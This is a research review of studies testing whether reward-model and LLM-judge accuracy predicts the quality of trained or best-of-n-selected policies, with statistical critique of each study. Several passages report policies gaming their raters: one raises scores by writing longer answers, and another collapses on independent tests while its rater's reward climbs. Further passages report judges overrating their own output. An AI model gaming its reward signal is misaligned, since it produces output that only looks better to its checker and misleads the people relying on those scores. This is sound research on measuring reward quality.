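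Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes nine unrelated raters. Three developers supplied two raters each, and the two from Athene came first and second. Frick and colleagues also tested the raters on maths, coding and other questions with answers that a program can check. The published averages from these tests correlate with the Arena scores at about 0.60. Removing one rater, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation to about 0.33.

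The comparison also tried many predictors. It covered five measures on five sets of checkable questions and seven measures on seven categories of human votes, or 74 combinations before averages. If none of these combinations had any real relationship with the outcome, and all were independent, the chance that at least one would reach 0.77 would be about 40%. The combinations overlap heavily, which lowers the chance. Accuracy was also already the standard measure, so it would have been the natural one to pick in advance.

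Frick and colleagues got a second figure, 0.80, by looking at the categories in which each rater did worst. They suggest that a policy exploits its rater's weaknesses, which is plausible. But I would discount this figure more heavily, because it is the highest they found when they varied how they combined the categories after the results were in.

Noise in the votes has little effect on the correlation. The nine scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.92. Correcting for this would raise the correlation from 0.77 to 0.80, but the calculation leaves out variation between training runs because each rater was used to train only one policy.

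The sample was also narrow. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose recent raters with high scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark for reward models, because those would be the hardest to tell apart. Within this group, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final results. This suggests that the score was of little use to a developer choosing among the leading raters, which is the choice developers face. It doesn't show that a higher score makes a rater worse, because the range of scores was restricted and, with only nine raters, a true correlation of zero would produce values between −0.67 and 0.67 in 19 studies out of 20.

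Two features of the design probably helped the raters' accuracy predict how well the policies did. The raters and the policies were both measured using votes from the same website, with similar prompts and voters. Like best-of-n, DPO as used here depends only on how a rater orders the 16 answers, so closely spaced scores do no harm.

### Good for selection, less so for reinforcement learning

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses directly. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most from real users and not previously published. On most items the rater has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading raters scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

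For the best-of-n experiment, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and similar skills. The experiment then measured how well the model would have done if each of 113 raters in turn had picked its answers. This takes no training, so the experiment could include far more raters than any other study. The raters' benchmark scores correlated with the results at 0.87, with a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91 if the raters are treated as independent.

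Some of that strength comes from using a sample that ranged from poor raters to the best available. Many of the 113 raters were also variants that Malik and colleagues had trained themselves with different settings. The figure probably overstates how reliably one could choose between two good raters.

With PPO, the relationship between a rater's benchmark score and the trained policy's results mostly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting policy separately with each of 17 raters and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Raters with the lowest benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies with about the same average, close to the 60.3 that the Tulu developers had reached with DPO.

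Some of the highest-scoring raters did markedly worse than this. These raters were built from Llama Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both models descend from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Performance also dropped when a rater had been trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used. Trying a second KL penalty setting didn't remove the gap for the raters built from Llama Instruct.

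For each rater, the researchers reported PPO results from the best checkpoint (the best saved version of the policy) across a variety of settings. This is sensible for a developer who can test every checkpoint, but it hides any damage that a flawed rater does later in the run. Decent raters may therefore have produced similar results partly because the researchers picked policies saved before such damage occurred.

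*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Nvidia. Engineers there trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, whose RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2, and used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with the largest reward model did best on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user prompts with an LLM judge, when scores were adjusted for style. It also beat the policy trained with the smallest by about 3 points on a mathematics competition. On coding tests, the policies' scores differed by less than a point.

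Wang and colleagues concluded from these and other runs that raters with low RewardBench scores usually produced badly aligned policies, but that the highest-scoring rater didn't reliably produce the best one. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 mean little. A rater's resistance to exploitation mattered more. The policy trained on the 7-billion-parameter rater raised its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter rater.

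The training recipe also affected the results obtained with a given rater. With the smallest rater, training under one recipe collapsed after about 350 steps, and the best policy before the collapse had an ArenaHard score of 46.6, without the adjustment for style. Changing how the algorithm averaged its updates and limiting extreme scores kept training stable for 950 steps and raised the ArenaHard score to 50.8. Such changes made little difference with the largest rater. A developer who compared the two raters under only one recipe could therefore badly misjudge the size of the gap between them.

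### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer raters write out a rationale before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two of these, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, to train separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The two raters' accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests even as its scores from the rater rose steadily.

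Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the raters' rationales. In one constructed example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. A rater correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only cites its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that rater could presumably learn to add bullet points instead of expressing sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's came with a rationale that didn't match the reference.

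The fidelity score is the share of answer pairs on which a rater gets both the verdict and the rationale right. Across the raters used to train policies, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three benchmarks, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96.

The published figures appear to come from a comparison of seven raters, and much of fidelity's advantage over accuracy is due to one of them, RRM-32B. Among the other six, accuracy correlates with policy quality at about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65, and fidelity at about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92. Fidelity still does better on all three, but six raters provide only weak evidence. RRM-32B is still relevant because developers want to foresee a collapse and its accuracy score did not predict this one, but it is a single case.

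Shang and colleagues ran the broadest of these reinforcement learning comparisons, with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. They ran each combination of reward model and policy three times and averaged the results, for a total of 156 runs in the main experiment. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the reference reward.

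The corrected version of accuracy doesn't count a misranked pair against the rater if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average. Choosing the top rater by this measure usually lost less of the possible improvement than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations were below 0.4 for all four policies, and some were negative.

With 13 raters, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.8, which overlaps widely with the interval around Frick and colleagues' 0.77. The true correlation could be 0.5 in both studies. The result was similar for four policies, and again with different prompts and a different reference reward, which is some evidence against that explanation, although all of these results may come from the same group of raters.

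### When the form of the verdict changes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the LLM judge the same and changed its scoring format. The judge checked each answer to a medical or scientific question against a list of criteria, either answering true or false for each criterion or giving a rating from 0 to 10. They trained two small Qwen policies with GRPO, using two different judges, and tested each policy on two question sets from its field.

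Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of the 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would do better in 10 or more comparisons about 23% of the time by chance, so the total alone is weak evidence that ratings are better. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, although they made the judge less accurate in all four settings where Zhang and colleagues checked it. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight, although they made the judge more accurate in three of its four settings.

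Ties are probably the reason. If a judge marks the same criteria as true for all eight answers in a GRPO group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. An accuracy test that only checks whether a criterion is met doesn't measure whether a judge can tell that one answer meets it better than another.

Accuracy and usefulness did go together in another of their comparisons. Judges that gave the verdict before the explanation trained the best policy in 12 of 16 settings and were the most accurate in five of eight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge starts with a mistaken explanation, it then produces a verdict to match.

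### The results side by side

The table gives the correlation between a rater's accuracy and the quality of the policy, or the nearest equivalent where the researchers reported no coefficient.

| Study | Raters | Policy | Method | Criterion | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B | Best-of-n | Another of the ten reward models | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Llama 3 8B | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | 0.64 |
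| Chen and colleagues | Reward models saved at different stages | T5, three sizes | PPO | Three other reward models | Best at moderate accuracy |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Tulu 3 8B | Best-of-16 | Seven benchmarks | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Tulu 3 8B | PPO | Nine benchmarks | Level among decent raters; some top scorers did badly |
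| Wang and colleagues | 4 | AceReason-Nemotron 7B | GRPO | ArenaHard, maths and coding | Largest and most accurate did best on ArenaHard |
| Lai and colleagues | About 7 | Qwen3 8B | RLHF | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Four, of 1 to 3 billion parameters | RLOO | Another reward model | Below 0.4, some negative |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 judges, two verdict formats | Two small Qwen models | GRPO | A larger LLM judge | No consistent relationship |

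The high correlations all come from best-of-n and DPO, which use only the order of a rater's scores. The theory predicts this, but the studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the pattern to the method from the table alone. Two studies provide better evidence because each tried both kinds of method on a single policy. Wen and colleagues found that the correlation was modestly lower with PPO than with best-of-n, and Malik and colleagues found that it was much lower.

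None of the policies in the table has more than 8 billion parameters. A much stronger policy would require the rater to make finer distinctions and might also be better at finding the rater's weak points, but none of these studies tested that.

### Does it matter that other models keep the score?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that models scored most of the outcomes. Only Frick and colleagues asked people to judge them. Wen and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Shang and colleagues used reward models. Zhang and colleagues used an LLM judge, as do several of the benchmarks in the other studies. A policy that scores better on these measures may only be better at producing responses that models rate highly.

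The low correlations are hard to dismiss as an artefact in the study by Shang and colleagues, who used the same reward model, ArmoRM, to decide which answers a rater should prefer and to score the finished policies. Any biases the raters shared with ArmoRM should therefore have raised the correlation, but it was still low. The pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the policies instead.

The objection is stronger against the high correlations, such as R-Align's. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from Google, wrote most of the reference rationales, compiled the rest from human comments, and decided whether a rater's own rationale matched the reference. Three of the eight tests of policy quality (WildBench, ArenaHard and MultiChallenge) also depend on LLM judges, while the other five have answers that a program can check.

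The best rater in that study raised the policy's average on the three LLM-judged tests from 47.4 to 69.5, while the average on the five checkable tests slipped from 57.8 to 57.0. All six policies with published results scored slightly below the starting model on the checkable tests, so all the measured improvement came from the judged ones. Across these six policies, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlates at about 0.84 with the judged results and 0.32 with the checkable ones. Six policies are too few to be conclusive, and the judged tests may well capture real improvements in conversation that a maths test would miss. But the evidence that good rationales predict good policies consists largely of high scores from LLM judges for policies trained on the preferences of other models.

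Zhang and colleagues' design has a similar weakness. GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished policies and was also one of three models that decided, by majority vote, whether a judge's verdict was accurate. Ratings worked best for the judge GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family. A style common to both models could explain some of the seven wins out of eight.

Six of the seven benchmarks in Malik and colleagues' best-of-n experiment have definite right answers or rules, so a judge's taste can't inflate the 0.87. But they measure whether the policy gets a sum right or follows a formatting rule, which is only part of what people want from an assistant.

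Even the human votes are not a final outcome, and style influences them. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the raters' accuracy on human votes predicted the adjusted scores slightly less well than the original ones, while their accuracy on checkable questions predicted both equally well. Some of the 0.77 therefore probably reflects raters and voters favoring the same styles.

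### Would accuracy on the policy's own answers do better?

Defenders of accuracy can reply that these studies often measured it on general benchmarks, which contain prompts that never appear in the policy's training and answers the policy would never produce. On this view, accuracy would predict the results of training well if developers measured it on the training prompts and the policy's own answers.

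There is decent evidence that a mismatch in prompts matters. As Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite more of the benchmark prompts, accuracy on the benchmark became a worse predictor of PPO results. Malik and colleagues found that policies performed worse when the rater had been trained on different prompts. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike the rater's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so they trained the policy only on prompts the rater had been trained on.

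However, a rater's accuracy on a subject does not always predict results on that subject well. In the best-of-n experiments of Wen and colleagues, accuracy on maths prompts was the best predictor of results on maths prompts, with a correlation of 0.61. Under PPO that correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on every other subject predicted the maths results better. They suspect that training on one kind of prompt changes how the model being trained answers the others.

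There is little evidence that a rater's accuracy on the policy's own answers predicts later results better than its accuracy on other answers. Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from four models, including the policy. Under PPO, the correlation was 0.65 for the policy's own answers and 0.61 for the original benchmark answers, a difference within the margin of error. Under best-of-n, the policy's own answers gave a correlation of 0.64, the lowest of the four models and well below the 0.75 for the original answers.

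Shang and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompts they used for training. They also tried giving more weight to answers that the policy was likely to write, but this didn't consistently help. Zhang and colleagues came closest to the conditions of actual use by testing their judges on answers that the policies had written during training. On those answers, the ratings from GPT-OSS-20B looked less accurate than the true/false verdicts, but training on the ratings produced better policies.

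A possible explanation is that the policy changes during training. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by their reference score and tried different mixtures. Accuracy best predicted the best-of-n result when the rater had to tell middling answers from poor ones, and the PPO result when it had to tell very good answers from middling ones, presumably because PPO training soon moves the policy up into that range. A test built from the starting policy's typical answers would contain too few very good answers. Increasing the number of answers per prompt from two to five raised the correlation under PPO slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67.

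So a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should probably test a rater on the training prompts, but with answers better than the policy can usually write today. Because they had trouble with mismatched models, Malik and colleagues also suggest using the training data and settings of a leaderboard's top reward model to build a new one from the same model as the policy, rather than downloading the original.

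## Experiments that use a rater to pick the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling tests a rater more directly than training does because the model stays the same. The learning rate, the KL penalty or a training collapse can't affect the result, so the gain depends only on how the rater orders the answers to each prompt. Sample sizes can also be much larger, because every prompt is a data point and the same answers can be used to test any number of raters.

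Malik and colleagues showed with their 113 raters that those with higher benchmark scores pick better answers. That helps a developer choose a rater, but it doesn't show how much of the possible improvement the rater will deliver. Recovery measures this:

recovery = (quality of the rater's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. A rater that does no better than chance has a recovery of 0%, and one that always picks the best answer has 100%. Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which the rater picks the best answer.

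Top-1 accuracy and recovery can differ widely. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20, and the rater picks the second. Its top-1 accuracy is zero, but its recovery is 97%. If the qualities are instead 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, picking the second gives a recovery of −27%, because 0.70 is below the 0.74 that a random pick would average.

### Good overall, poor within a prompt

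The most detailed study of this kind is Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers to each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. A judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The study treated a stored reference score for each answer as the true score.

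This is the judge whose correlation with the reference fell from 0.47 across all answers to 0.27 within a prompt. Recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%), and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Other figures in the paper imply that, on a 100-point scale, random picks averaged about 76, the judge's picks about 78 and the best answers about 85.

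To see where the 0.47 comes from, write each score as the average for its prompt plus the answer's deviation from that average. The deviations sum to zero within every prompt, so they are uncorrelated with the averages, and the overall correlation splits into two parts:

overall r = r_between × √(b_judge × b_reference) + r_within × √(w_judge × w_reference)

Here b is the share of the variance in scores that lies between prompts, and w is the share within them. The between-prompt share was 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, so the square roots are 0.77 and 0.22. The second part is then 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 comes from the judge and the reference agreeing on which prompts tend to get good answers. That agreement doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt, and a judge that ordered them at random could still show an overall correlation of 0.41.

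An invented example shows the extreme case:

| Request | Quality of answer A | Quality of answer B | Rater's score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert a recipe from cups to grams | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Explain a tax rule | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Prove a difficult theorem | 30 | 20 | 25 |

The scores correlate with quality at 0.98, yet the rater can only toss a coin between A and B, so its recovery is zero.

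If quality and noise are normally distributed and there are no ties, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, by the same arithmetic that turned a validity coefficient of 0.71 into 71% of the possible gain in the earlier example with 16 answers. Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 of the prompts, and this rule worked quite well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
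|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery was within about 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The overall correlation overestimated recovery by 11 to 23 points.

Recovery also depends on which answers the judge chooses from. The dataset includes a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model told to be unhelpful. Adding it raised the main judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing among the other four. Developers usually draw all the candidates from one model, which makes them harder to tell apart. In a pilot that did this, GPT-4.1-mini had an overall correlation of 0.70 and a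 within-prompt correlation of 0.29, but a recovery of only 2.2%. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be much higher.

### Ties

The main judge gave the same score to both answers in 66.5% of pairs, compared with 16.1% for the reference scores. When answers tie for the highest score, the developer has to pick one of them at random.

The judge used only about 20 different scores, but that alone shouldn't do much harm. Landesberg found that cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels, with the noise held fixed, lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The bigger problem is probably that the judge used one score far more than the rest. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of the judge's scores for 480 answers from a public sample of the same project's data were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

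Recalibrating the scores without changing their order leaves the rater's picks unchanged and tied answers still tied. Breaking ties helps only if whatever breaks them reflects the quality of the answers. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the rater's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

A more promising fix is to show the judge two answers together and ask which is better. When Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery, measured here for a choice between two answers, rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs had tied on separate scores even though the reference preferred one answer. When the judge compared the answers in these pairs directly, it nearly always picked one, and 78.5% of those picks were right.

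The 61.2% doesn't apply to a choice among four answers. The 7,000 pairs include 500 in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and the judge got almost all of those right. Choosing among four also depends heavily on comparing the best answer with the second-best, and direct comparison was least accurate, at 66.3%, when the gap in quality was small. Using the available comparisons to pick the best of four gave a recovery of 51.3%, compared with 20.7% for separate scores, but only 0.02% of prompts had all six comparisons that four answers require.

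Landesberg then ran a stricter test in which the judge made all six comparisons for every prompt. Direct comparison did worse than separate scores. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with scores. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with scores. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that comparing is worse in general, but they give no reason to expect a large gain from comparing.

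### Who produced the reference scores

GPT-5's 79.8% in the strict test is hard to reconcile with the 21.0% in the main study, where the judge was supposedly also GPT-5. The origin of the data probably explains the difference.

The paper takes its reference scores, which it calls "oracle" labels, as given from an earlier project, Landesberg and Narayan's *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). That project used Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five model set-ups. GPT-5 produced the reference scores, and GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, was the judge. The download page for the project's software, PyPI's *Causal Judge Evaluation*, also lists GPT-5 as the oracle, and Sood found the same division of roles in the notes to the released data. People vote on answers at Chatbot Arena, but the reference scores did not use those votes. A remark in the paper's appendix, that the gap between correlation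 and selection is not specific to human labels, could leave the impression that people supplied the scores.

If the judge in the main study was GPT-5, it was predicting scores from the same version of the same model, yet the correlation was only 0.47. It seems more likely that the main study used the stored scores from GPT-4.1-nano and misnamed the judge. Elsewhere in the paper, Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against scores from GPT-5.2 and found correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within a prompt, almost identical to the main result. The paper also lists the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, as 0, a setting Landesberg and Narayan could not select for GPT-5.

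The central argument still holds, because the split into two parts applies to any two sets of scores. A judge's scores can correlate fairly well with the reference scores overall and still be poor at picking the best answer, whoever produced the reference. But the 21.0% measures how well one model, probably a small one, finds the answer that GPT-5 would score highest. It doesn't show how well a strong judge finds the answer that people prefer or that works best for them. GPT-5.2's lead over the other four judges may also be partly due to its similarity to GPT-5.

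The evidence that direct comparison fixes the problem is weaker. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the direct comparisons, then both the format and the judge changed between the 21.1% and 61.2% results. GPT-5 also set the reference scores. In the strict test, where the same model did both the separate scoring and the direct comparisons, the advantage of direct comparison disappeared.

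### Picks checked against right answers

Selection was also poor when the reference scores didn't come from a model. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 maths problems, each with 32 answers already marked right or wrong, and recovery was 30%.

The broadest test with mostly objective criteria is JETTS, a benchmark from Salesforce that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, built to measure how much judges help when a model writes several answers. Ten judges with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters picked from ten answers to each question, on eight test sets covering maths, coding and following instructions. One of the ten was the greedy answer, which a model writes by taking the most probable token at every step. Greedy answers tend to be better than randomly sampled ones, so Zhou and colleagues used them as the baseline:

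helpfulness = (judge's picks − greedy answers) / (best answers − greedy answers)

Comparing a judge's picks with the greedy answer is a harder test than recovery, since a developer can always use the greedy answer and skip the judge. On this scale the greedy answer scores zero, and random picks scored −0.19. Four of the ten judges scored below zero, so using them was worse than not sampling. The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 0.18, which is a recovery of roughly 31% when measured from random picks.

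Nearly all the judges helped most with following instructions and less with maths, and they mostly made results worse on code. The good result for instructions needs some discounting because the judges helped on average on only one of the two test sets, AlpacaEval, where another model, GPT-4 Turbo, decides which answer is better. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer obeys the instructions, neither direct comparison nor separate ratings beat the greedy answer on average.

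The maths experiments also compared judges with majority voting, which needs no rater and picks the most common final answer. No judge reliably beat it. The two best 70-billion-parameter judges clearly beat it on grade-school problems, but only when the policy was fairly weak.

Judges with similar accuracy on fixed pairs could differ much more in how well they picked the best of several answers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic scored only about 4 points below the 70-billion version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness was 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the larger version. Zhou and colleagues point out that RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. Style gives fewer clues when all ten answers come from the same model.

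Direct comparison usually beat separate ratings in JETTS, unlike in Landesberg's strict test. The ratings ran only from 1 to 5, and the most lenient judges gave all ten answers the same high mark, so breaking ties could help more. Comparing every pair of ten answers takes 45 calls to the judge, while rating each answer separately takes ten. Which format picks better seems to depend on the judge and the scale, so a developer would have to test both formats on the number of answers they plan to use.

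These judges are old, but *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found similar problems in judges of research agents, which are models that search for evidence and write up what they find. The judges were less accurate when they had to find the one verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with a single alternative. Having more alternatives explains some of that drop. A judge that chooses correctly in 80% of pairwise comparisons, with independent errors, would choose the verified result over each of five alternatives only 33% of the time. A developer who has only measured accuracy on pairs may not expect the drop.

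*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges pick from 16 programs per coding problem and determined which programs were correct with unit tests, which run the code and check its output. The judges from the Qwen family overrated their picks, by 0.59 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters judging its own programs and by 0.38 for one with 8 billion. Llama and Mistral judges went from too harsh to far too generous on the same programs when one word was changed to make the instruction lenient instead of strict. Asking a judge to commit to its own solution first reduced the overrating only if the judge could solve the problem, and it made the overrating worse for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which couldn't. Overrating every program equally wouldn't change which one the judge picks, but it would mislead anyone who used the winning score to decide whether the code was ready to use.

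Raters have picked well under easier conditions. Landesberg measured a recovery of 86.7% on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where most items have a single correct answer. A detailed checklist may also help. Zhang and colleagues gave judges a list of criteria for each question, and the policies' answers improved when these judges picked the best of several. The study's test sets also score answers against such lists, so the gains show that judges can find answers that meet a given list, which is easier than knowing which criteria belong on the list.

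## Rater scores compared with randomized tests on real users

Best-of-n experiments show whether a rater can pick the answer with the best reference label. Companies with AI products can also check a rater's scores against what users do, usually with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to the current version (the control) or a changed version (the treatment), then compares the average outcome in the two groups.

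Suppose a company rewrites the instructions for its customer support agent and wants to know whether more customers get their problem solved. If it switched everyone over and compared this month with last month, a billing error or a holiday could explain the difference. If it randomly assigns customers to the old or new instructions during the same period, both groups go through the same billing error, so only the new instructions or chance can explain a difference between them. The outcome also comes from customers rather than a model, so it is much less likely to share the rater's biases.

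A/B tests are slow, and their results are noisy unless many customers take part. If about 60% of customers get their problem solved, a company needs roughly 53,000 customers in each group to measure a change in that rate with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and the effects of product changes are often that small. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which each test takes seven days and typically resolves only a handful of the candidates that teams want to compare. With a good rater, a company could score changes offline (without showing them to users) and run A/B tests only for the doubtful cases.

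Even an A/B test usually measures a surrogate. A customer who doesn't write again may have given up.

### Four levels of validity

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) of Spotify asks what a company needs to know before releasing a change without an A/B test. An "eval" is a fixed set of tasks on which a judge scores the product's output. A change's eval effect is the new version's average score minus the old version's, and its online effect is the difference an A/B test would find. Schultzberg distinguishes four claims that people make when they call an eval valid.

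| Level | What the eval gets right | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The quality of single answers | Agreement between judge and human labels |
| Cross-system | Which of several quite different models is better | Benchmark scores against human preferences |
| Unit | How users fare within one A/B test | Score and outcome for the same users |
| Trial | Which product changes help users | Eval effects and online effects of many past changes |

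Most validation of raters is at the first two levels, but a decision to release a change depends on the fourth. The name comes from medicine, where researchers ask whether, across many clinical trials, a drug's effect on a biomarker predicts its effect on survival.

The best-known test of a surrogate, proposed by the biostatistician Ross Prentice in 1989, compares patients who have the same value on the surrogate. Their outcomes should not depend on which treatment they received. For the support agent, customers whose replies scored 8 should do equally well under the old and the new instructions. Checking this requires a score and an outcome for the same customer. Offline evals rarely provide both, because the judge scores replies to test tasks while the A/B test observes customers.

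Without such a condition, a company can encounter the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with better outcomes, yet the change makes outcomes worse. In an invented example, 60% of replies under the old instructions score well. The company solves the problem for 80% of customers who get a well-scored reply and 40% of the rest, which is 64% overall. Under the new instructions, 80% of replies score well, but the replies are so curt that the two success rates fall to 70% and 30%, and the overall rate falls to 62%. Prentice's condition fails here because customers whose replies have equally good scores do worse under the new instructions.

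Even if the condition held in every past test, it wouldn't tell the company which future changes to release. Schultzberg proves this with a construction that amounts to four equally common kinds of change:

| Change | Eval effect | Effect on the outcome of one extra point of score | Online effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

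Within each test, the score accounts for the whole effect of the change on users, so Prentice's condition holds exactly. But half the changes help users and half harm them, whether the eval effect is 1 or 2, so a company that saw only the eval effect could do no better than chance at predicting whether a change would help.

The reverse can also happen. In a second construction, every change has the same effect online as in the eval, so the eval predicts online effects perfectly. But individual scores are so noisy that knowing which version a user saw still helps predict the outcome once the score is known, so Prentice's condition fails. Neither kind of validity therefore implies the other, and a company can learn about the trial level only from a record of past changes.

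### Noise, and a judge that treats the two versions differently

The record will usually make the eval look worse than it is. In Schultzberg's running example, the true eval effects of different changes have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the eval measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The online effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points and a standard error of 0.3. The reliabilities are then

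eval effects: 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

online effects: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5

Suppose eval effects truly explain 60% of the variance in online effects (an R² of 0.6), and the two sets of measured effects have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The observed R² will then be about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, by the squared version of Spearman's attenuation formula. A team that looked only at the observed R² might abandon a useful eval.

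Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known noise variances before calculating R². In simulations with 200 past changes, equal amounts of signal and noise, and a true R² of 0.5, the uncorrected R² averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated. If a team runs its judge on the same sessions that the A/B test measures, a group that happens to get easy customers looks better on both measurements. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the corrected R² averaged 0.86 when the true R² was 0.6.

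A judge's own mistakes matter less than one might expect, provided that it makes them equally often on both versions. Take a judge that passes 90% of good replies and correctly fails 95% of bad ones. If the new version raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, the judge reports

new version: 0.90 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 60.25%

old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

The gain of 2 points shrinks to 1.7. If every change shrinks by the same factor, the correlation between eval effects and online effects doesn't change.

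Now suppose the judge is slightly worse at recognizing good replies in the new version's style, and passes 87% of them instead of 90%. The new version's score becomes 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%, which is 0.25 points below the old version's, even though the new version is really 2.0 points better. Running more tasks would make the company more certain of the wrong answer, because it reduces random error but not the judge's bias.

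A 3-point difference in a judge's accuracy between the two versions would be hard to notice in an ordinary agreement study. If the company knew only that the difference was no larger than that, an observed effect of −0.25 would be compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2. Schultzberg suggests having people label replies from both versions to estimate the difference directly. This seems most worthwhile when the two versions use different models, because judges are known to favour output like their own.

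### Ship, test or kill

With a record of past changes, a company can turn an eval effect into a prediction. Under the simplifying assumption that true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution,

predicted online effect = average online effect + slope × (eval effect − average eval effect)

In the running example, the average effects are 0.05 points online and 0.5 on the eval, and the slope is about 0.093. An eval effect of 2.94 points therefore predicts an online gain of about 0.28 points. This prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so there is a 10% chance that the change has no effect or does harm.

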